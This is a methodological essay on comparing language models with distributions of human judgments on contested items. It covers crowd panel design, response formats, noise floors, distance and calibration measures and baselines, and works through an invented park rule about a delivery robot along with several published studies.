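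Whoever the readers are, the evaluator has to check that they are paying attention, and agreement with the majority is not a fair test of this on contested items. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgments on each of 4,645 language-inference items. To screen crowd workers, Nie and colleagues collected 50 judgments on each item in a separate pool and kept the items on which more than 95% of people agreed. Workers had to get five of these easy items right before they could start, and then practised on 10 to 12 more. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who gave four wrong answers in a row. For about two-thirds of the dataset, 40% of workers failed the entry test. In a test of rule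 interpretation, a 5 kg dog and a 60 kg dog could serve as the easy items.

The instructions warned workers that an automatic detector would estimate their accuracy and might disqualify them, which is risky for contested items. Workers who cannot tell which items are checks then have a reason to give whatever answer they think others will give. Hannikainen and colleagues also had people play a two-player game that rewarded them for coordinating without communicating, and found that this made them stick more closely to a rule's literal meaning. They suggest that the literal meaning is a focal point, an answer that each player can expect the other to choose. A threat of disqualification could similarly make the panel more literal-minded than the population it came from. It is safer to tell workers that many of the items have no correct answer and that only mistakes on obvious ones count against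 them.

### What to ask

The same person can give different answers to "Does the robot violate the rule?", "Should the park let the robot in?" and "How would ordinary readers understand the rule?" Suppose the invented robot is bringing insulin to a visitor with diabetes. A reader may think that it violates the rule, that the attendant should let it in anyway, and that most people would say it isn't a vehicle.

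For a rule-interpretation item, the target should be readers' verdicts on whether the rule is violated. But readers who want to let the robot in may answer "not violated" if they have no other way to say so. This could partly explain the influence of moral opinion in Hannikainen's experiment, as could a sincere belief that a harmless act does not break a rule meant to prevent harm. An evaluator can investigate by asking half of the readers only whether the rule is violated, and asking the other half, on the same page, both that and whether they would let the robot in. If "not violated" is clearly less common in the second group, some of the first group's "not violated" verdicts were opinions about what the park should do.

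Asking how ordinary readers would understand the rule can make an informed panel look unanimous about a contested item. It is more useful to ask what percentage of readers would answer "violated". The average of these estimates should not replace the distribution of people's own answers, since people may misjudge each other. But some evaluators ask a model to predict that distribution, and the estimates show how well people make the same prediction.

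### Which answers to allow

Most evaluators use forced choice, which requires each reader to pick exactly one verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue for response sets, in which readers mark every verdict they find reasonable. They studied how to choose a judge model by comparing its ratings with people's, but their argument applies to any item with more than one reasonable answer.

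Their argument starts from how people use ratings. One website may want to remove every comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while another may want to remove only comments that are toxic on every reasonable reading. Both need to know which ratings a reader found reasonable. A forced choice records only the rating the reader picked, so the reader in effect decides how to treat ambiguous comments, which should be the website's decision.

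Here are two invented groups that give the same forced choices about the robot:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mark only "violated" | 18 | 6 |
| Mark only "not violated" | 12 | 0 |
| Mark both | 0 | 24 |
| Forced choice | 18 to 12 | 18 to 12 |
| Find "violated" reasonable | 60% | 100% |
| Find "not violated" reasonable | 40% | 80% |

In group B, the 24 readers who find both verdicts reasonable split evenly when they have to choose one. Nobody in group B objects to "violated", while 12 people in group A do.

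Nobody can work backwards from the forced choices to the response sets. Write v for the share of readers who mark only "violated", b for the share who mark both, and f for the probability that someone who finds both reasonable picks "violated" when forced. Then

forced-choice share for "violated" = v + f × b.

The evaluator sees only the total, which is 0.6. Even if the evaluator knows that f is one half, b can be anything from 0 (group A) to 0.8 (group B), with v falling from 0.6 to 0.2 to compensate. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced choices determine the response sets if and only if the task is "fully specified", meaning it has one answer option for every possible response set. With two verdicts, it is enough to add a "Maybe" option and tell readers to choose it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. With three verdicts there are seven possible sets, so it is easier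 to let readers tick every verdict they find reasonable.

Using "Maybe" this way avoids the problem with making "unclear" the answer key, because the evaluator counts "Maybe" as one more answer and nobody has to treat it as the correct one.

Guerdan and colleagues then examined how much the format matters when choosing a judge model. They took 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, on properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency, and had eight commercial models rate each item ten times in each format. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to model the human response sets. They assumed that someone who picked the negative rating, such as "not toxic", would also have found the positive one reasonable with probability β, and repeated the analysis with different values of β.

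In the invented robot item, if "violated" is the positive rating, the share of readers who find it reasonable is 0.6 + 0.4β, which is 60% when β is 0 and 72% when β is 0.3. A park authority that acts whenever at least 70% of readers find "violated" reasonable would ignore the robot in the first case and ban it in the second, although the forced choices are identical.

The models' own values of β varied widely, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. Such differences can make the wrong judge model look best. Suppose the people are group B. One model marks a single verdict every time, "violated" in 60% of its answers and "not violated" in 40%. Its forced choices match the people's exactly, but its response sets are 40 points too low for both verdicts. Another model's response sets match group B's perfectly, but its forced choice is always "violated", which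 is 40 points too often. An evaluator who looks only at forced choices will pick the first model, even though the second matches people's judgments of which verdicts are reasonable.

Something similar happened with the toxicity ratings, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight models under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When Guerdan and colleagues compared the models' filtering decisions with those based on the modelled human response sets, Mistral Small came first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse. These figures come from the August 2025 version of the paper. The final NeurIPS version covers nine models and reports gaps of up to 31%. On the fluency task, one comparison of forced-choice distributions favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this choice added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The format mattered less on one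 of the language-inference tasks, where the same model came out best either way.

Directly comparing response sets picked the best judge models across all the tasks. With the right distance measure, comparing forced-choice distributions did almost as well until β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Comparing only the majority ratings did worse even when β was small. An evaluator who already has forced choices does not have to start again, because 100 ratings in both formats were enough to estimate the missing response sets nearly as well as if β had been known.

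The proof that forced choices lose information does not depend on the experiments, but the size of these effects is less certain. Guerdan and colleagues did not ask people for response sets, so the experiments do not show how often people would mark more than one rating. They also gave every item in a task the same β, but on rule items β would probably be near 0 for a 60 kg dog and much higher for a 25 kg one. They defined a good filtering decision in terms of response sets, so it is not surprising that comparing response sets led to the best decisions.

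The word "reasonable" makes response sets ambiguous too. A reader may mark a verdict because he could hold it himself, or because he accepts that a sensible person could hold it. On the second interpretation, all 30 readers, including those with firm views, might mark both verdicts for the robot because they know that people disagree. The evaluator should therefore say which meaning is intended. One solution is to ask "Which verdict would you give?" and then "Could you just as well have given the other one?" The first answer is a forced choice, and the two answers together give a response set limited to verdicts the reader could hold himself. This adds one question per item and requires slightly more thought from the reader.

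### How many people to ask

Even a perfect model will not match a panel exactly, because the panel is only a sample. Suppose that 60% of all competent readers would answer "violated" and that a model gives exactly this figure. If p is the true share and n is the number of readers, the panel's share varies around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At p = 0.6 this is 0.089 for 30 readers and 0.049 for 100. When errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 times the standard error (more exactly, √(2/π) times). The perfect model therefore misses the panel's share by about 0.07 on average with 30 readers and 0.04 with 100. This unavoidable distance is the noise floor. The table compares it with the average distance for a model whose estimate is 5 percentage points off:

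| Readers per item | Standard error | Perfect model | Model that is 5 points off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.089 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.024 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With 30 readers the two models are hard to tell apart, and with 100 the difference is fairly clear. Adding more items makes the average distance more precise but does not lower the floor, so a perfect model would still have an average distance of about 0.07 on a thousand items with 30 readers each. A model that scores well below the floor on a large test has most likely been exposed to the panel's answers.

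The floor also depends on how much readers agree on an item. With 30 readers, it is 0.07 for a true share of 60%, 0.04 for a share of 90%, and 0 if everyone agrees. An evaluator who compares a model's scores on contested and settled items should calculate the floor for each group. Otherwise, the model may seem to do worse on contested items only because the panel's shares are less certain there.

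ChaosNLI shows how misleading very small panels can be. Two-thirds of its items came from two older datasets with five judgments per item, and Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five people had agreed. After they collected 100 new judgments per item, the most common answer changed on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% of those from the other. The original judgments split 3 to 2 in favour of "yes, it follows" on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise is "falling to safety", and on whether a woman wearing headphones on a bench is listening to music. The new judgments split 50 to 50 on the parachute item, while 93 of the 100 on the headphones item were that the description leaves the matter open.

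Larger panels need not be very expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to about 5 cents per judgment, or at most about $23,000 for 464,500 judgments, and finished in about a month. At that rate, 100 judgments on each of 100 rule items would cost $500. The real cost would be higher, because a rule with its case takes longer to read and think about than their items, on which workers typically spent only 10 to 13 seconds.

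Adding more readers cannot recover information that the response format does not record. Under the ChaosNLI instructions, people who felt uncertain had to choose the category they thought best, so the 50-50 split over the parachute does not show how many people were uncertain.

### Comparing people with people

An evaluator can also measure how much people vary without a formula, by dividing the panel at random into two halves, measuring the distance between their distributions, repeating this with other random divisions, and averaging the distances. When there are two verdicts, the distance is the difference between the two halves' shares for "violated". If one half of the invented panel contains 11 of the 18 "violated" readers and the other contains 7, the shares are 73% and 47% and the distance is 0.27. The average over all possible divisions is about 0.14.

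That is twice the noise floor of 0.07, as expected. Each half has only n/2 readers, so its share has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the gap between two halves is the sum of their variances, 4p(1 − p)/n, so the gap's standard error is twice that of the full panel's share. The floor is therefore about half the average distance between halves. For the ChaosNLI item about the parachute, two groups of 50 would typically differ by 0.08, and the floor for the full 100 is 0.04. For the headphones item, the figures are 0.04 and 0.02.

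This matters because evaluators like to report that a model is as close to people as people are to each other. Suppose a model's distance from the invented panel of 30 averages 0.10 over many similar items. That is less than the 0.14 between two halves of the panel, but clearly more than the 0.07 a perfect model would achieve.

Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*. Five trained students labelled passages from the debates by whether the speaker expressed solidarity with migrants, opposed it, did both or did neither, and on what grounds. Kostikova and colleagues compared votes using total variation distance, which equals the gap between shares when there are only two verdicts. For passages with at least three human labels, they split the students at random ten times and found an average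 distance of 0.45 between the groups. The distance between the students' votes and the models' was 0.49 for three language models combined, 0.57 to 0.59 for single models, and 0.75 when the predictions were shuffled among the passages.

Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. The shuffled predictions do show that the models respond to the individual passages. But with so few students, the human figure of 0.45 is a poor measure of how far apart people's views are. If a passage has three votes, dividing the students into two groups leaves one of them alone. On an item with two verdicts, the expected distance between a lone reader and any other group from the same population is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.48 at p = 0.6, however large the other group is. The comparison also favours the three models together over each single one. They treated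 a single model as 100% certain of its label, so on a 60-40 item it could never get closer than 0.4, whereas three models can divide 2 to 1. They also compared the models with all of the students' votes together, which are less noisy than the votes of the smaller student groups. The remaining gap between 0.49 and 0.45 therefore probably understates how far the models are from the people.

Comparing random halves of a panel measures only the variation that comes from sampling a few people out of many. Both halves come from the same place and answered in the same weeks, so they will usually resemble each other more than two panels from different countries would. To find out how well the target generalizes, an evaluator has to recruit a separate panel.

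### First reactions and considered verdicts

All these calculations assume that readers already have views for the evaluator to sample. Most people have at some point considered whether a dog is large, but someone who has never thought about delivery robots may give a quick verdict and change it after ten minutes' reflection.

VariErr and Judgment Sieve offer some evidence that reflection and discussion change judgments, but neither asked people to apply a written rule to an unforeseen case before and after discussing it. The evidence therefore does not show whether a 60-40 split over the robot would last.

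Either first reactions or considered verdicts can be a legitimate target. An evaluator who wants to know how visitors will understand a sign at the park gate should use first reactions, since few visitors will stop to deliberate. A model that helps decide appeals against fines should be compared with people who have heard the arguments on both sides.

To see whether the difference matters for an item, the evaluator can collect a verdict, show each reader the best reasons that other readers wrote for both verdicts, and ask again. Another group should answer twice without seeing any reasons, because some people will switch anyway. The evaluator should count individual changes as well as totals. If five readers move from "violated" to "not violated" and five move the other way, the panel still divides 18 to 12, but a third of its members have changed their minds. If nine of the 12 who answered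 "not violated" switch and nobody else does, the division becomes 27 to 3, which shows that the original division reflected only first impressions.

Showing people written reasons, unlike letting them talk, keeps their verdicts separate. If the 30 readers discuss the robot in six groups of five and every group reaches a consensus, the evaluator has only six independent verdicts, and the noise floor rises from 0.07 to about 0.16.

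## Comparing a model's answers with the human distribution

Once an evaluator has a panel's verdicts, they can ask a model to decide the case itself ("Does the robot violate the rule?") or to predict other people's verdicts ("What percentage of readers would say that the robot violates the rule?"). A model can do one of these well and the other badly. The human distribution is clearly the right standard for predictions, but it may not be for the model's own decisions.

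### Predicting the split and deciding the case

A park attendant might meet ten identical delivery robots in a week and turn them all away. On the invented robot item, 60% of readers would agree with her each time. Her record of 100% "violated" is 40 percentage points from the human distribution, but that doesn't make her a bad attendant, and she may know that many people disagree with her. An attendant who turned away six robots and let in four would match the distribution exactly but be much worse at the job, because he could not explain to the owners why he treated identical robots differently.

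A split in answers describes a population, not how any single decision-maker would answer. Suppose 18 of the 30 readers are sure that the robot violates the rule and 12 are sure that it doesn't. A model that answered "violated" 60% of the time would match the panel's split, but none of the readers would answer that way.

There is still a case for requiring a model's own verdicts to divide as people's do. If 100 parks each let their own attendant decide about the robot, about 60 would ban it and 40 would let it in. If all 100 asked the same model, they would all get the same answer, and the reading that 40% of people favour would disappear from practice. Some people would welcome that uniformity. Others could ask the model to report that readers disagree and let each park choose, which seems better than having it answer at random. The requirement makes most sense when a researcher uses a model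 to simulate a survey, because the simulated respondents should then disagree about as often as real ones.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues generally for comparing models with human distributions instead of relying on accuracy. It also cites a suggestion by Alm (2011) that, where there is no real ground truth, it may be more useful to ask whether an answer is acceptable than whether it is right. Acceptability is a good standard for decisions. An evaluator with response sets could accept any verdict that, say, a third of readers find reasonable, and test separately whether the model can predict the split. Both verdicts on the robot would then pass, but a model that predicted unanimous agreement with its own verdict would do badly on the second test.

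### Getting a distribution from a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt labels the two verdicts A and B and asks for a single letter, an evaluator can read off the probabilities of the two letters. The evaluator can also ask the question many times, with the model's randomness setting (its temperature) above zero, and count the verdicts. A third method is to ask the model to state the shares, as in "60% violated, 40% not violated". Researchers call these stated shares a verbalized distribution.

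Token probabilities and repeated sampling normally show how a model decides, while stated shares show what it predicts. These methods can give very different results. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeatedly asking a model to name one travel destination produced very little variety, whereas a single request for shares produced 34 or 35 destinations. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (defined below) between the two distributions was 0.61 to 0.64, which is large given that the maximum is 0.69 or 1, depending on the base of the logarithm.

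Token probabilities tend to be too extreme. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) reports this problem in most of the models it covers, whether or not their preferred answer is correct. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, demonstrated the problem with a biased coin. They told a model how likely the coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails did not match the odds in the prompt. The match was much better when the model wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated the odds.

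Meister and her co-authors then asked models to answer survey questions, and to rate their interest in books, as members of a particular group would. These are GPT-4's average distances from the real answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| Stated shares | 0.23 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.27 |
| A written sequence of 30 answers | 0.28 |
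| Equal shares for every answer | 0.36 |
| Raw token probabilities | 0.55 |
| Everything on the most common human answer | 0.71 |

GPT-4's raw token probabilities matched the human distribution less closely than equal probabilities for every answer would have. Temperature scaling, which flattens a model's probabilities by dividing their logarithms by one constant and rescaling the results to sum to one, removed most of the error. The raw probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were popular, but they were too extreme.

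Stated shares also predicted the human distribution better in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which compared them with ten repeated answers in 120 settings, using judgments about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. Stated shares were closer to the human distribution in 92.5% of settings on randomly selected items and in 98.3% on items that strongly divided people. But they were better at identifying the majority answer in only 28.3% of settings.

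However, the comparison was not quite fair to repeated sampling, because Ni and colleagues' sampling prompt asked for the label that people were most likely to choose. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would name the majority answer all ten times, which is 0.40 away from a 60-40 split. The experiment is good evidence that stated shares predict the human split better, but it provides little evidence of how a model's own verdicts would vary.

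*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, including ChaosNLI, and also found that stated shares worked better than token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions. This training improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and made them worse where people are divided. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposite effects of the training, which helps a model follow the request but also narrows its distributions. This is a problem for contested items because nearly all the chatbots people use have had such training.

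Long reasoning may not help either. On the items that divided people most, Ni and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers beat comparable chat models in only 18% of 50 settings. But asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of settings. In a sample of 40 items on which the two kinds of model disagreed, the reasoning models mostly assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way, while the chat models considered how people with different backgrounds might respond. That assumption would be particularly harmful on rule-interpretation items, where the aim is to predict how differently people apply a rule.

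Those experiments used models that have since been replaced, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none tested written rules like the park's. An evaluator should therefore run a small comparison of methods on the model being evaluated. The comparison may have to leave out token probabilities, because most commercial providers reveal them only for the few most likely tokens. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret for a model that reasons before it answers. Its reasoning has often determined the answer before it writes "A" or "B", so the probabilities reflect that one line of reasoning rather than the range of verdicts the model might reach.

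Repeated sampling avoids that problem but needs many samples. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used five per question. If a model would answer "violated" 60% of the time in the long run, an estimate from five samples is off by 0.17 on average, and one from 100 samples by 0.04. This error adds to the noise in the human panel. With ten samples, even a model whose long-run rate was exactly right would be about 0.14 away from a panel of 30 readers, twice the noise floor of 0.07.

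### Measures of distance

Write p for the human share of a verdict and q for the model's share. The simplest measure adds up the absolute differences over all the verdicts:

Manhattan distance = Σ |p − q|.

Total variation distance is half of this. If the model gives 0.9 to "violated" and 0.1 to "not violated" on the invented robot item, each share is off by 0.3, so the Manhattan distance is 0.6 and the total variation distance is 0.3. Papers use both, so an evaluator has to check which one a figure refers to. The distances below are total variation unless another measure is named. The soft Brier score, given in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), squares the differences instead:

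soft Brier score = Σ (p − q)².

This makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

Cross-entropy uses logarithms:

cross-entropy = −Σ p ln q.

Cross-entropy is the average penalty a model receives over randomly drawn readers, where the penalty for each reader's verdict is −ln q and q is the probability the model gave that verdict. The penalty is 0.11 for a verdict the model gave a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 for one it gave 0.1. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

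A perfect prediction does not bring the cross-entropy down to zero. If the model says exactly 0.6 and 0.4, it still gets 0.67 nats, which is the entropy of the human distribution. Subtracting this leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p ln (p / q),

which is 0 for a perfect prediction. It isn't symmetric, so swapping the human shares and the model's usually gives another number, and it has no upper limit. Nie and colleagues preferred a measure without these two drawbacks for ChaosNLI. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q) / 2:

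JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m).

Nie and colleagues report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 if the logarithms have base 2.

The next table shows these measures for six possible predictions on the robot item, where the human shares are 0.6 and 0.4. The first column gives the model's shares for "violated" and "not violated".

| Model | Picks the majority verdict | Total variation | Soft Brier | Cross-entropy (nats) | KL (nats) | JS distance |
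|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | tie | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | no | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | yes | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0.40 | 0.32 | infinite | infinite | 0.49 |
| 0.15, 0.85 | no | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The model at 0.9 scores higher on accuracy than the model at 0.4, because only the model at 0.9 puts most of its probability on the majority verdict. The model at 0.4 scores better on every distance measure because its answer reflects how closely readers are divided, even though it is wrong about which side is larger.

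Training can also improve a model's accuracy while worsening its distance to the human distributions. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on ChaosNLI. Rewarding it for putting probability on the majority label raised its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, but its Jensen-Shannon distance to the human distributions worsened from 0.38 to 0.48. Rewarding it instead for matching the human distributions, with extra weight on the most contested items, lowered the distance to 0.18 and raised accuracy to 0.77. The lower distance is expected, since the reward was based on it, but the higher accuracy means that a developer does not necessarily have to give up accuracy to get better distributions.

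The order of the answers matters if readers use a scale, but neither table so far accounts for it. Suppose readers of the invented dog item choose between "clearly allowed", "probably allowed", "probably violated" and "clearly violated", with shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Compared with these shares, one model's answers shift 0.2 from "probably violated" to "clearly violated", and another's shift 0.2 from "clearly violated" to "clearly allowed". Both models have a total variation distance of 0.2, although the second model's mistake is worse.

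Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes this into account. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share moved times the number of steps it moves. The first model has a distance of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the second has 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With only two verdicts there is one step, so Wasserstein distance equals total variation. The calculation treats all steps as equally large, which is questionable if readers see a bigger difference between "probably allowed" and "probably violated" than between "probably" and "clearly".

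Entropy correlation measures whether a model is less certain on the items where people disagree more. The evaluator computes the entropy of the human distribution and of the model's distribution for each item, then correlates the two sets of entropies across the test. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) uses this correlation to complement Kullback-Leibler divergence, partly because the models in that study were not trained directly on this correlation.

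The correlation between model and human entropies does not depend on which verdict people prefer. Shares of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same entropy as shares of 0.6 and 0.4, so a model that reversed the split on every item would still get a correlation of 1. Ni and colleagues, who correlate variances instead of entropies, give an example in which the true shares on two items are 0.4 and 0.5 and the model predicts 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation is 1, but both predictions are 0.3 too low. A high correlation is enough if the evaluator only wants the model to flag contested items for human review. If someone will rely on the predicted shares, the evaluator also needs to measure their distance from the human shares.

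### The dispute over cross-entropy

Rizzi and colleagues (2024) assessed the measures that researchers use for soft labels and found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties. They considered Manhattan and Euclidean distance more suitable for tasks with two answers, according to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a shared task that has since replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance. (Euclidean distance is the square root of the soft Brier score on a single item.)

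Cross-entropy can seem strange. A perfect prediction on the robot item scores 0.67 nats, while a perfect prediction on an item where everyone agrees scores 0, so a model's average depends on how contested the items are. More seriously, the model at 1 and 0 has an infinite cross-entropy on the robot item, whereas the model at 0.15 and 0.85 scores 1.20. Total variation ranks the first model better, at 0.40 against 0.45. A single infinite score also makes the average over a thousand items infinite, however good the other 999 predictions are.

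Defenders of cross-entropy can reply that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities that he or she actually believes. Suppose a forecaster believes that a randomly chosen reader will answer "violated" with probability 0.6, and the evaluator scores the forecast q against one such reader. The expected logarithmic penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln (1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. If the penalty is the absolute distance from the reader's verdict, its expected value is

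0.6 × (1 − q) + 0.4 × q = 0.6 − 0.2q,

which is lowest at q = 1. The forecaster would do best by claiming certainty.

The problem shrinks gradually as the number of readers per item grows. Suppose that 90% of all competent readers would say "violated" and the panel has five members. All five will say so 59% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 will be 0.12 away from the panel's share on average, while one that predicts 1 will be only 0.10 away. In general, the prediction with the lowest expected distance is the median of the shares that panels of that size would produce. This median is always within one vote of the true share, so with 30 readers the two differ by at most about 3 percentage points.

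*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) calls total variation distance a proper scoring rule. This is correct if the evaluator knows the true distribution, because only an exact prediction has a distance of zero, but not if the evaluator scores predictions against single votes or very small panels.

Being proper is not enough to justify cross-entropy, because the soft Brier score is also proper and is always finite. It gives 0.32 to the model at 1 and 0 and 0.41 to the model at 0.15 and 0.85, so it ranks the first model as closer to the human distribution, as total variation does and cross-entropy does not. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize a model for ruling out a verdict that 40% of readers give. Cross-entropy's infinite penalty has some justification, since the output of the model at 0.15 at least shows users that readers disagree,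 while the output of the model at 1 gives no sign of it. Jensen-Shannon distance also ranks the model at 0.15 as better, but is always finite.

Cross-entropy works particularly badly with repeated sampling. If a model says "violated" in all ten of its answers, the evaluator has to replace the zero for "not violated" with a small number before taking a logarithm. Evaluators commonly add one imaginary answer for each verdict, which makes the shares 11/12 and 1/12 and the cross-entropy 1.05 nats. If the same model gives 100 identical answers, the shares become 101/102 and 1/102 and the cross-entropy rises to 1.86 nats, so the score is much worse only because the evaluator asked more often.

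For panels of 30 or more, total variation is a sensible main score because it is easy to understand: 0.10 means that the model's shares are off by 10 percentage points. With smaller panels, the soft Brier score is safer. It also has the advantage that an evaluator can subtract the noise. If a panel has n readers and the true share is p, the expected soft Brier score on an item with two verdicts is

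2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p) / n.

The second term comes only from the sampling of readers. If s is the share in the panel, the evaluator can estimate this term as 2s(1 − s) / (n − 1), which is 0.017 for an 18 to 12 split, and subtract it from the score. Averaged over many items, the remainder is the model's own error.

### Calibration when readers disagree

Evaluators often check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The evaluator groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size.

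Baan and colleagues show why calibration error fails on contested items when accuracy means agreement with the majority verdict, as it normally does here. Suppose a test has 100 items like the invented robot item, each with a true split of 60 to 40 and a panel large enough to get the majority right. A model that perfectly predicts the human distribution has a confidence of 60% on every item. Its preferred verdict always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% and its calibration error is 0.40, the gap between its accuracy and its confidence. A model that is 100% certain of the majority verdict every time has a calibration error of 0, so the first model could reduce its error only by predicting the human distribution less well.

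The same thing happened on real data. Baan and colleagues took the part of ChaosNLI that comes from an older dataset called SNLI, and compared three sets of predictions. One came from RoBERTa, a small language model, and another from RoBERTa after temperature scaling. The third simply copied the shares of the 100 human votes:

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
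| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The human shares had the worst calibration error of the three, and temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's. But scaling only slightly reduced the distance between RoBERTa's predictions and the human distribution. It left fewer items on which the two were far apart, but also fewer on which they matched almost exactly, because it flattened good and bad predictions alike.

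Baan and colleagues propose judging calibration item by item instead. Besides total variation, they use the model's entropy minus the human entropy, which is negative if the model is too sure. On the robot item, the human entropy is 0.97 bits. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so it scores −0.50. They also count how often a model ranks all the answers in the same order as people do, which is a stricter version of accuracy when there are more than two answers.

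Another option is to keep the groups but replace the majority verdict with the readers' votes. Among all the items for which a model predicts about 60% "violated", about 60% of the votes should be "violated". *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) includes a measure adapted to vote shares in this way. It no longer penalizes the perfect predictor, but it is too easy to satisfy on its own. If half of the items have a true share of 90% and the other half 30%, a model that predicts 60% for every item is perfectly calibrated by this measure, even though each prediction is off by 30 points.

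### Reading a score

A distance of 0.11 is hard to interpret on its own. The noise floor shows how well a perfect model would do, and a constant guess shows how well a model could do without reading the items. The simplest constant guess, 50% for every item, can be hard to beat because human shares on contested items are close to 50%, as *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure* also warns.

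Here are the average distances for an invented test with 30 readers per item. Half of the items have a true split of 60 to 40, and on the other half everyone answers "violated".

| | Contested items | Settled items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0.07 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Always 50% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Always certain of "violated" | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% on contested items, 95% on settled ones | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

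On the contested items alone, a perfect prediction scores only 0.04 better than a constant guess. The model in the last row does no better there than the constant guess, although its overall score of 0.08 looks good. Its scores show that it can tell contested items from settled ones, but they don't show that it can predict how answers to the contested items split. Reporting only the overall score would hide this. Including contested items with many different splits, some with a majority for "not violated", helps because a constant guess does worse on such a set.

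Ni and colleagues tested language models on items selected for strong disagreement, where between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. A constant guess of 50% could therefore be off by at most 0.17 on these items. The models' average distances, for each dataset and prompting method, ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, and even the best individual results were mostly worse than 0.17. Ni and colleagues concluded that some training methods and prompts predict disagreement better than others. That may well be true, but on these items the typical model was less accurate than a constant guess of 50%.

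Part of the reason may be how the items were chosen. Many had only a handful of annotators, and a panel of five will split 3 to 2 about a quarter of the time even if 80% of all people would give the same answer. A model that correctly predicted 80% for such an item would look too confident. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of the panel to sort items into contested and settled, and the other half to score the model.

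Hu and colleagues build a constant guess into their score:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of a uniform guess).

A score of 0 means that the model did only as well as a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share, and 100 means a perfect match. Dividing by the uniform guess's distance on each item would mean dividing by zero whenever people split evenly, so Hu and colleagues divide every item by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

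A score of 100 may be out of reach, because the formula leaves out the noise floor. On the contested items in the invented test, a perfect model has a distance of 0.07 and a uniform guess has 0.11, so the perfect model would score only about 36. Hu and colleagues chose datasets with many participants, which reduces this problem. With small panels, it is better to divide the model's improvement over the uniform guess by the largest possible improvement. A model with a distance of 0.09 on the contested items would then be about halfway between a uniform guess and a perfect model. On a short test this fraction will be unreliable, because the gap between the two is so small.

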